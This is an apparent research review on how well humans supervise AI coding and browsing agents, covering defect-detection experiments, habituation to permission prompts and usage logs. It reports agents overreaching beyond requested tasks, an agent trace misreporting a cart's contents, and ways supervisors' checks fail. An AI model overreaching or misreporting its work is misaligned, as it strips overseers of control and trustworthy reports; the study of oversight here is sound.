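Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. People with more of it found more of the defects that can be seen only by comparing separate parts of a program, but it made little difference for other defects. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues note that training can't significantly increase working memory. A supervisor can instead reduce how much they have to remember, for example by asking the agent to deliver a large change in parts that make sense separately. Agents produce long changes quickly, so supervisors will probably need to do this more often than reviewers of human-written code.

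### Experience and familiarity

The experiments give little evidence that people with more years of programming or reviewing experience catch more defects. In the file-order experiment, each step up the scale of review experience was associated with 5% higher odds of finding the discount error. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Fregnan and colleagues' regression, runs from 33% lower odds to 64% higher. For the shipping error, the odds were 39% higher, with an interval from 13% lower to 120% higher. Both intervals include no effect as well as a fairly large benefit.

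In *Less is More*, each step up in professional experience was associated with 2% lower odds of finding the password leak, again with a wide interval (32% lower to 42% higher). Each step up in how actively participants considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code was associated with 2.3 times the odds of finding it. The same habit had no significant effect on finding the MD5 problem, and people who think about security may differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a company choosing someone to check an agent's security-related changes should ask what the person has practised rather than how long they have worked.

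Familiarity with the particular files may matter more than general experience, although the evidence is mostly opinion. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. The survey did not measure how many defects either kind of reviewer caught. The experiments by Braz, Fregnan and their colleagues can't show whether familiarity helps, because they deliberately used code that no participant had seen before. The claim is still plausible, since someone who maintains a shop's invoicing code is likely to know, for example, that it sends some invoices twice on purpose.

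### An author who can explain and learn

When reviewers at Microsoft couldn't understand a change, they could ask the person who had written it. That person might know things that appear nowhere in the code, such as a customer's complaint or an approach that had already failed. An agent can also answer questions about its work, but it can draw only on its training, its instructions and the material it has read. If nobody has written down why the shop sends some invoices twice, the agent can't give the real reason, and it may give a plausible one that the supervisor has to check. The supervisor does have one advantage over a colleague who sees only the pull request, because the supervisor requested the change and knows its purpose.

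Human programmers also learn from having their work reviewed, which Fagan considered one of the most significant benefits of inspection. Programmers found out within days which errors they tended to make, and usually made fewer of them later in the same project. A coding agent's underlying model doesn't change when a reviewer leaves a comment, so the agent may make the same mistake in its next task unless a supervisor adds the lesson to its written instructions or the product stores it.

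Writing code also makes people familiar enough with it to review changes well. Bacchelli and Bird warned that if the author of a change is the only expert on that code, nobody else is qualified to review it. If an agent writes most of a program, there may be no human expert, and the people who approve the agent's changes will have to learn the code mainly by reviewing it.

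## Experiments on checking an agent's work

Passing tests can make an agent's finished work look ready before anyone has read it. Experiments on this situation are recent and mostly small. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a supervisor's daily work. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code.

### Defects that pass the tests

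The participants, aged 19 to 35, each did six short Python tasks that resembled a gym's record-keeping. They read a brief listing the requirements and asked the agent to write a single function, which it put straight into the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in the work, the code had to pass a set of hidden tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic behaviour.

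The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and visibly failed the tests in the third, where a comment pointed out the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order, so about 12 people encountered each silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Input that reveals it | Fixed |
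|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings out of time order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
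| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Combine duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | One tag in both spellings | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

In the billing task, the last in the table, the agent's code had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but it left out refunds too. A sensible test could miss the mistake. If a member has one charge of $40 and another of $25 that the gym cancelled, the total should be $40, which is what the faulty code gives. Rerunning the supplied example may miss it too. A participant could find the mistake by testing a $40 charge that was fully refunded, where the code gives $40 instead of zero, or by reading the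 lines that handle refunds.

One or two lines of input are enough to reveal each defect in the table. Running the right test took almost no effort, so the hard part was thinking of it, which was evidently much harder for some defects than for others. With 12 people per task, the 95% confidence interval is about 0% to 38% for the class times and 43% to 95% for billing. Perhaps the billing defect was easier to find because most people know what a refund should do, whereas the class-time defect was a "less than or equal to" in place of "less than".

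The overall 39% therefore depends as much on these six defects as on the people looking for them, and it is a poor estimate for working developers. The researchers planted the defects in single functions, which current agents rarely get wrong. In real projects, silent defects are more likely to occur in large changes or involve requirements that nobody wrote down. Two-thirds of the tasks also started with faulty code, a much higher rate than in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

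### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each person's checking got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
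| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without a targeted test. If the supervisor's job were only to refuse bad work, counting those two with the 30 recognized defects would give a detection rate of 45%.

Almost everybody did some checking, so telling people to check would have changed little. Of the 43 misses, 6 came from relying on the required tests alone and 23 from checks that weren't specific to the task, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In another 5, the participant tested a plausible risk but not the actual fault. Only 9 misses came later, when 5 participants didn't understand a result that revealed the defect and 4 recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

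One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task never mixed upper and lower case, tried a mixture and saw the code fail. Another ran the tests and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Several left the checking to the agent by asking it to handle edge cases or write tests. That can work only if the supervisor understands what the agent's tests cover and leave out.

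The boundaries between stages are somewhat uncertain. Two researchers independently sorted a sample of the material and agreed on 75% of it. They could also see only what participants did, so someone who read the code silently and reasoned well about it might look inactive.

People may look at revealing evidence and miss its meaning because they see what the code is supposed to do. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 students who had taken one programming course read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read AI-written code for the same problem and predicted what that code would produce. One function was meant to reverse each word in a list and then sort the results, so that "cat" and "dog" become "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, which gives "dog" and "cat".

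The students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59% of cases when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. They did significantly worse on faulty code. Although Zi and colleagues had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students gave the intended output at least once when the code would have produced something else. Many also didn't know the Python features used in the code. The code came from Code Llama, a model that is now well out of date, but the tendency to read the intention into the code comes from the students and may well persist with newer models.

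Experienced programmers also have trouble recognizing faulty material. Some researchers have proposed that people check short assertions about what a program must do, so that they have less code to read. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether AI-written assertions correctly described small functions. The participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones.

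Programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions (the detection rate *d*) and 26% of the correct ones (the wrongful refusal rate *w*). If half of all assertions are wrong, an assertion that a programmer accepts has a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 50% for an unchecked one. This is a small improvement for about two minutes of a programmer's time.

The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it requires two 1s, so it raises an error when the function correctly returns one. Only 10% of participants identified this assertion as wrong, while 92% recognized the correct version as right.

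Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Participants often compared the parts of the assertion with the parts of the description, which works well when a requirement is missing. They judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they had worked through a counterexample. In 14 of the 18, they used it to confirm an existing suspicion. A counterexample probably helps most when the work looks right, as with the charge and equal refund, but participants seldom tried one then. They relied at least partly on intuition in only 12 of the 50 judgements, but those 12 included 7 of the 11 errors.

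### Programming skill and practice with agents

In the gym tasks, people who rated themselves better at Python fixed a larger share of the silent defects. The 6 beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the 7 advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend is statistically significant (*p* = 0.041), but the beginner and advanced groups are very small. The beginners encountered about 12 silent defects in total and fixed 2, so one more fix would have raised their rate to 25%. The self-ratings may also be inaccurate, and people who rated themselves higher may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the result.

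Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Experiments on human-written code also gave little evidence that years of experience help. The gym tasks may have given a different result because people could run the code, which gives good programmers more ways to use their skill. Another possible reason is that most people in the assertion study had at least moderate Python proficiency, which makes a difference between strong and weak programmers hard to detect. With 36 participants, the link in the gym tasks could also be partly due to chance.

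The results on experience with AI tools are more consistent. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and fixing silent defects. People who often gave agents long tasks checked no more thoroughly than people who rarely did. Kaufman and Murali found no link between accuracy and how much people used language models, and neither did Zi and colleagues. These studies were small enough to miss a moderate effect. They also measured how often people use the tools, not how well they understand the ways agents fail.

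On this evidence, companies have no good reason to treat heavy use of coding agents as a qualification for supervising them. Programming skill is probably a better qualification, though even the advanced group let through about four in ten silent defects.

### Confidence and effort

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Kaufman and Murali also found that average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether a judgement was right or wrong. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking developers how sure they are before a release.

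People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with their own usual rating. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on the same five-point scale, for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally claimed to be thorough didn't necessarily check more. Supervisors might do better to ask whether they checked a change as closely as usual than whether they feel confident about it.

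Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be the time it took to fix the defect. In the assertion experiment, nobody had to fix anything, but people who correctly rejected a faulty assertion still took longer than people who accepted one (123 seconds against 97). Some of that extra time may have gone into confirming a suspicion. Neither experiment assigned people to spend more or less time, so the results don't show how many more faults people would catch with an extra five minutes.

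Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and cursor movements. People spent 62% of the time not typing in successful cases, against 43% in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring a supervisor's attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore easily misclassify careful people as idle. Heart rate didn't distinguish successful cases from unsuccessful ones, and eye movements did so too inconsistently to be useful.

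### Feedback and visible failures

After the first round, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they improved most clearly at understanding what they found. When participants produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognized the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in recognized and fixed defects remained significant after accounting for differences between tasks.

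Feedback is a plausible cause of the gain. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. But every participant saw the results, so practice with the interface could also explain it. Knowing that the tasks contain traps is also like being told to look for faults, as in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, where a security instruction raised detection. Developers seldom get such quick and complete feedback about defects they missed. Participants found more defects, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they did not become better at judging whether they had found them.

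Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure prompted participants to check more closely, but that a single success was enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the second group.

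Another reason for caution is that the contrast depends mostly on six people doing very badly. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them, and the 50% rate straight after a failure is only moderately higher. If the effect is real, supervisors are most likely to miss a silent defect soon after an agent recovers from an obvious mistake and starts to look reliable again.

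### Explanations, labels and comments

Agents usually describe their work. To test whether a good description can make up for a supervisor's limited time or skill, Kaufman and Murali added AI-written comments to some of the assertions. Exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and they raised average confidence from 3.99, with no comment, to 4.25. Vague descriptions are therefore especially risky, because they can make supervisors feel informed without helping them judge the work.

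Longer accounts of an agent's work raise similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on a web-browsing agent that keeps a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza with side dishes and believed the trace, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart on the website contained only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have helped, because only the cart showed the error.

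The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with linked evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The summaries covered different tasks, so the differences may not be due to the format. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, although a sensible plan is weak evidence that every step in it worked.

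Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list that linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

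Green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark. Such a display makes the agent's claims easier to read but no more reliable. The study was too small to measure the effects precisely, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in results. Still, a team that adopts a clearer interface should measure whether its supervisors catch more errors, because their confidence could be misleading.

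Believing that an AI wrote some code also changes how people read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it had this label. The difference was up to about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage, and negligible on very short ones.

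Reviewers' eyes jumped equally far between resting points with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of detailed reading, so they conclude that people read the labelled code no more thoroughly, though they spent more time on it. Many participants nevertheless believed they had been more careful. Jump length is an indirect measure, though, because someone may reason harder about a line without reading it differently. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many people found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time was useful.

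How some reviewers used the prompt may matter more. Of the 32, 14 used it in their review. Seven of those treated it at least partly as a requirement, looking back and forth to see whether the code did what someone had asked for. The other seven used it only as an explanation of what the code was for. Checking code against the request can reveal a mismatch that is invisible in the code alone, but not a mistake in the request itself, such as a forgotten rule about customers who order twice in a day.

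Comments written by an AI reviewer can also steer attention. An early experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), compared reviews that 29 developers wrote from scratch with reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments. Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it flagged. They reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Today's models would probably write better comments, so these results are weak evidence about current AI reviewers. But developers also concentrated on the flagged lines when the researchers gave them a list of every planted fault and presented it as AI-written, so better comments may not remove the effect. Tufano and colleagues recommended that developers finish their own review before reading the AI's.

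### Which competencies the experiments support

Of the skills that theory predicts supervisors need, designing a test that would expose a fault has the best support. In the gym tasks, most participants who missed a fault had not produced any evidence that would reveal it. When participants did produce such evidence, they fixed the fault in 26 of 35 cases. This is a correlation, however, and people who thought of the right test may already have understood the code better. Only a training study could show that teaching test design helps people detect more faults.

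A supervisor must also be able to tell what code does by reading it, and notice when a result contradicts the requirements. The students' predictions show how badly beginners can do at this, and the assertion study suggests that it remains difficult for professionals. General programming skill probably helps with both, but the size of the benefit is unknown, since one study of 36 people found a benefit and another of 86 did not detect one.

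The experiments largely don't test domain expertise, because the researchers supplied it. The gym briefs listed every requirement, and the functions in the assertion study came with descriptions. The browser study came closer to testing it when participants asked the agent whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only 2 of the 12 participants noticed. But the family was imaginary, so participants had no knowledge of where it lived to check the assumption against.

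None of these experiments tested whether people can foresee the effect of a dangerous command. The participants mostly judged finished work, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. Experiments on permission prompts come closer to testing this ability.

The experiments also give little evidence about how supervisors should divide their attention, because the gym participants had to complete every task, one at a time. The experiments don't show whether better-calibrated supervisors catch more faults when they have to choose what to check.

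## Experiments on repeated warnings and permission prompts

Permission prompts usually look much alike, and a developer can answer one in a second or two. Researchers don't appear to have studied how professional developers respond to such prompts over several weeks. The closest evidence comes from studies of warnings in browsers, phones and hospitals, and from one short experiment on agent permissions.

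### Habituation and reasoned neglect

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a mental model of a warning the first time it appears and automatically compares later warnings with it. When they match, the person pays less attention and relies on memory instead. Attention partly recovers after a break from the warnings and returns when the warning looks different.

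People can also decide to ignore a message because it is usually wrong, which is reasonable when checking costs more time than it saves.

Someone who has decided that database lookups are safe should still stop at a command that deletes a table, but a habituated person may not notice that the command is different. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. A developer who has sensibly stopped reading prompts can end up with the same problem, because they won't see the word that should make them reconsider.

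### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. In the standard versions, people continued past 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 9% of its warnings about phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). In Chrome, the figures were 23% and 18%. Nearly all of these warnings were correct.

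Warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity were less reliable, because they appear for badly configured sites as well as for attacks. People continued past 33% of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. In Chrome, untrusted-issuer warnings were the most common kind and the kind people continued past most often (82%, compared with 57% for expired certificates). People clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds and half of the expired-certificate warnings within 2.7 seconds.

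Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster clicking as warning fatigue. Clicking faster could also be reasonable, since a site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer produces the same error on every visit, and its regular users expect it.

Part of the gap between the browsers may arise because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour would count as continuing past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Comparisons of approval rates between coding agents have the same problem if one product remembers approvals and another doesn't.

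Extra clicks didn't deter people much. Of those who made the first two clicks needed to get past Firefox's identity warning, 84% also made the third. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of identity warnings. If a permission prompt hid a database address behind a similar button, people would probably not read it. Google later raised the share of Chrome identity warnings that people heeded from 37% to 62% by redesigning the warning to visually promote the safe choice.

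Akhawe and Felt couldn't measure expertise, so they used the operating system as a rough sign of it. Linux users continued past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users continued past only 14% of Chrome's malware warnings, compared with 24% for Windows users. These results give no reason to think that technical people are reliably more cautious.

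### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

Brain scans show that habituation begins quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual processing centres had dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. People's eyes rested on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days. It declined more slowly for warnings that changed their colour, symbol or movement.

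Participants in the scanner saw far more warnings than people see in ordinary life and had nothing to lose by ignoring them, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. The 102 students in the analysis downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. They saw about five permission warnings a day, and over a third of these listed something the instructions prohibited, such as deleting photos or charging the user's credit card. The instructions also said students could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

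At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with prohibited permissions. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The decline occurred even though all the students had passed a quiz on which permissions were prohibited. At the end, they still rated those permissions 6.0 out of 7 for concern, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. Part of the decline may have been a reasoned response, because students who installed a prohibited app saw no harm come of it. But that was true in both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point difference between them. Habituation is the more likely cause, even though students saw only about five warnings a day.

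### Alerts in medicine

Hospital software is a closer match for coding agents in that it interrupts trained professionals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

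Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer. If they became desensitised, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. The records fit overload better, but only in part. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

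Clinicians' acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not generally decline, but this is weak evidence against habituation. Only six reminders were suitable for the analysis, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of similar messages a year. Monthly averages also would not show most of the change if attention drops by the second exposure.

Physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners 0.9%, a difference that remained after adjusting for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more advice because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, greater expertise could lead to more overrides. Many overrides are medically correct, but the researchers didn't check which of these were, so the study can't show whether expertise protected patients or made physicians overconfident.

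*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which reported negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some hospital staff to ignore alerts or switch them off. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A developer who gets a permission prompt while writing other code is in much the same position.

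### An experiment on agent permissions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts from an AI agent directly. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

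Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approval of each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model had allowed 8 actions in advance, and 44 people decided the other 10. Those 10 included all the overreach.
- **Rules written in advance.** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The 5 actions outside these categories ran automatically.

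The prompts described each action in plain language. When they appeared, people approved this share of the overreach:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
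| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All overreach prompts | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of the actions nobody had requested and 6% of the required ones. They could tell the two apart, but they still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Long-term fatigue can't explain those approvals, because the whole session took about 11 minutes.

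Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Yan classified an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the person might welcome it, and someone offered travel insurance may well want it. Leaving out the airport call, which almost everyone allowed, lowers the three approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%. Other approvals are harder to excuse. People in the rules group approved 24 of 56 requests for kinds of action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

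Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people approved no less overreach. They had more reason to be suspicious, since they knew the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, and 7 of the 10 prompts were for overreach. They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, although that may be because the model had already handled the easy ones. Fewer prompts may prevent fatigue over months, but they didn't improve people's judgement here.

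### Why rules in advance did worst

Only "allow" and "never" rules settle a decision in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the assistant was about to act. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because most categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. "Never" for sending information would have blocked the user's reply to a dinner invitation, and "allow" would have let the assistant announce the trip publicly. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but people didn't know that when they wrote the rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". A developer who sets database commands to "ask" has likewise only postponed deciding whether to delete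 the invoice table.

People who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. The 66.8% approval rate therefore doesn't cleanly measure how writing rules affects people's judgement. Of the 23 people whose rule was "ask", 17 (74%) let the assistant read their private messages. Among all 35 people, including the 2 who had chosen "allow", the assistant read the messages of 19 (54%). That is still more than the 35% among people who approved each action, but the difference is about half as large as it is for the "ask" group alone.

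Recruitment is another complication, because only 16 of the 35 people in the rules group were assigned at random. Yan assigned people to the three designs at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the rules group.

A fairer comparison counts all overreach blocked by a person or a rule. On that measure, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less of it than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). In the randomised sample alone, the difference was 25 points (10 to 40). The rules group's difference from automated review was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the randomised result compares whole designs that differed in several ways, so it doesn't show which feature caused the difference.

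People reported feeling similarly in control in all three groups, so that feeling is as poor a guide to protection as confidence is.

### The effort of checking

Checking the code itself can also tire supervisors. Fan and colleagues studied this with 60 people who did Python tasks, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper. The researchers compared working without AI with three ways of using the same language model: suggestions inside the code, a chat window and a structured form of prompting.

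In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, AI help lowered people's immediate workload, sped them up and made their code more correct, but it also gave them more to check. The researchers estimated this "verification load" from failures, the time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches. It statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next. However, the researchers didn't assign the load, so other features of the harder sessions could have caused both the load and the rise in stress and fatigue. The experiment was mostly a single session, and it didn't test whether tired people missed more bad requests.

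*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased workload when people had to understand existing code. The different result may be due to the tasks. AI can do much of the writing, but people who need to understand code still have to do that themselves, and they also have to check the AI's explanation. People with more Java experience read code more efficiently without AI, but experience made no detectable difference to the extra effort of using AI. This matters for supervisors because they spend much of their time understanding code they didn't write.

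### Is approval fatigue a fault of design or of skill?

The phone experiment is the best evidence that the design of warnings is at fault. Students with the same knowledge behaved very differently after three weeks because of how their warnings looked. The improvement after Chrome's redesign also suggests this, as does the link in medicine between repeated reminders and lower acceptance. None of these studies found that expertise reliably prevented people from ignoring warnings.

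Better design has had limited success, though. Changing the look of the phone warnings slowed the decline but didn't stop it. For medical alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that proposals such as ranking alerts by severity have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred every overreach action to a person, but people approved nearly half of them.

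We can also learn little about skill from these studies, because their warnings were mostly easy to understand. Anyone knows what "delete your photos" means, but a developer who doesn't know what `TRUNCATE` does may approve it on the first morning, even when fully alert, and changing the prompt's colour won't help. Skill probably has a large effect on how many bad requests a supervisor catches at the start, even if prompt design has more effect on how quickly that number falls.

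Skill could also slow the decline or speed it up. A skilled developer needs less time to judge a command, so reading prompts stays worthwhile for longer. But the same developer may learn sooner that nearly all prompts are harmless and stop reading them.

The available long-run evidence doesn't settle whether software engineers become less careful with AI coding assistants over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers twice. One recalled being "a lot more cautious" six months earlier, while others said they now spent more time checking.

 

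An experiment could test whether developers approve harmful requests because repeated prompts wear them out or because they can't recognize the harm. Professional developers would do ordinary work with an agent for several weeks in a safe environment, while researchers planted harmful requests and randomly varied the number of prompts and the training. If trained developers caught more harmful requests at first but their performance declined just as fast as that of untrained developers, training would not prevent fatigue. Until then, a company whose developers approve a bad request can ask whether they would have refused it on their first day with the agent. If so, the prompts probably need to change; otherwise, fewer or better-looking prompts won't be enough.

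## What usage records show

Experiments on prompts last minutes or weeks, and participants know they are being studied. Companies that run coding agents have months of records of ordinary work by hundreds of thousands of people. But nobody planted known faults in that work, so the records usually show what supervisors did, not whether they were right.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

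Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On that reading, users learn to focus their supervision where it is needed. The same numbers are also consistent with users growing complacent and interrupting only when trouble is obvious.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because the switch to auto-approve could produce the whole rise without anyone watching more closely. As a simplification, assume that all sessions have the same number of turns and that people interrupt only when auto-approve is on, although they sometimes interrupt in manual mode too. New users would then interrupt 25% of their auto-approved turns (5% ÷ 20%), and experienced users about 22% (9% ÷ 40%).

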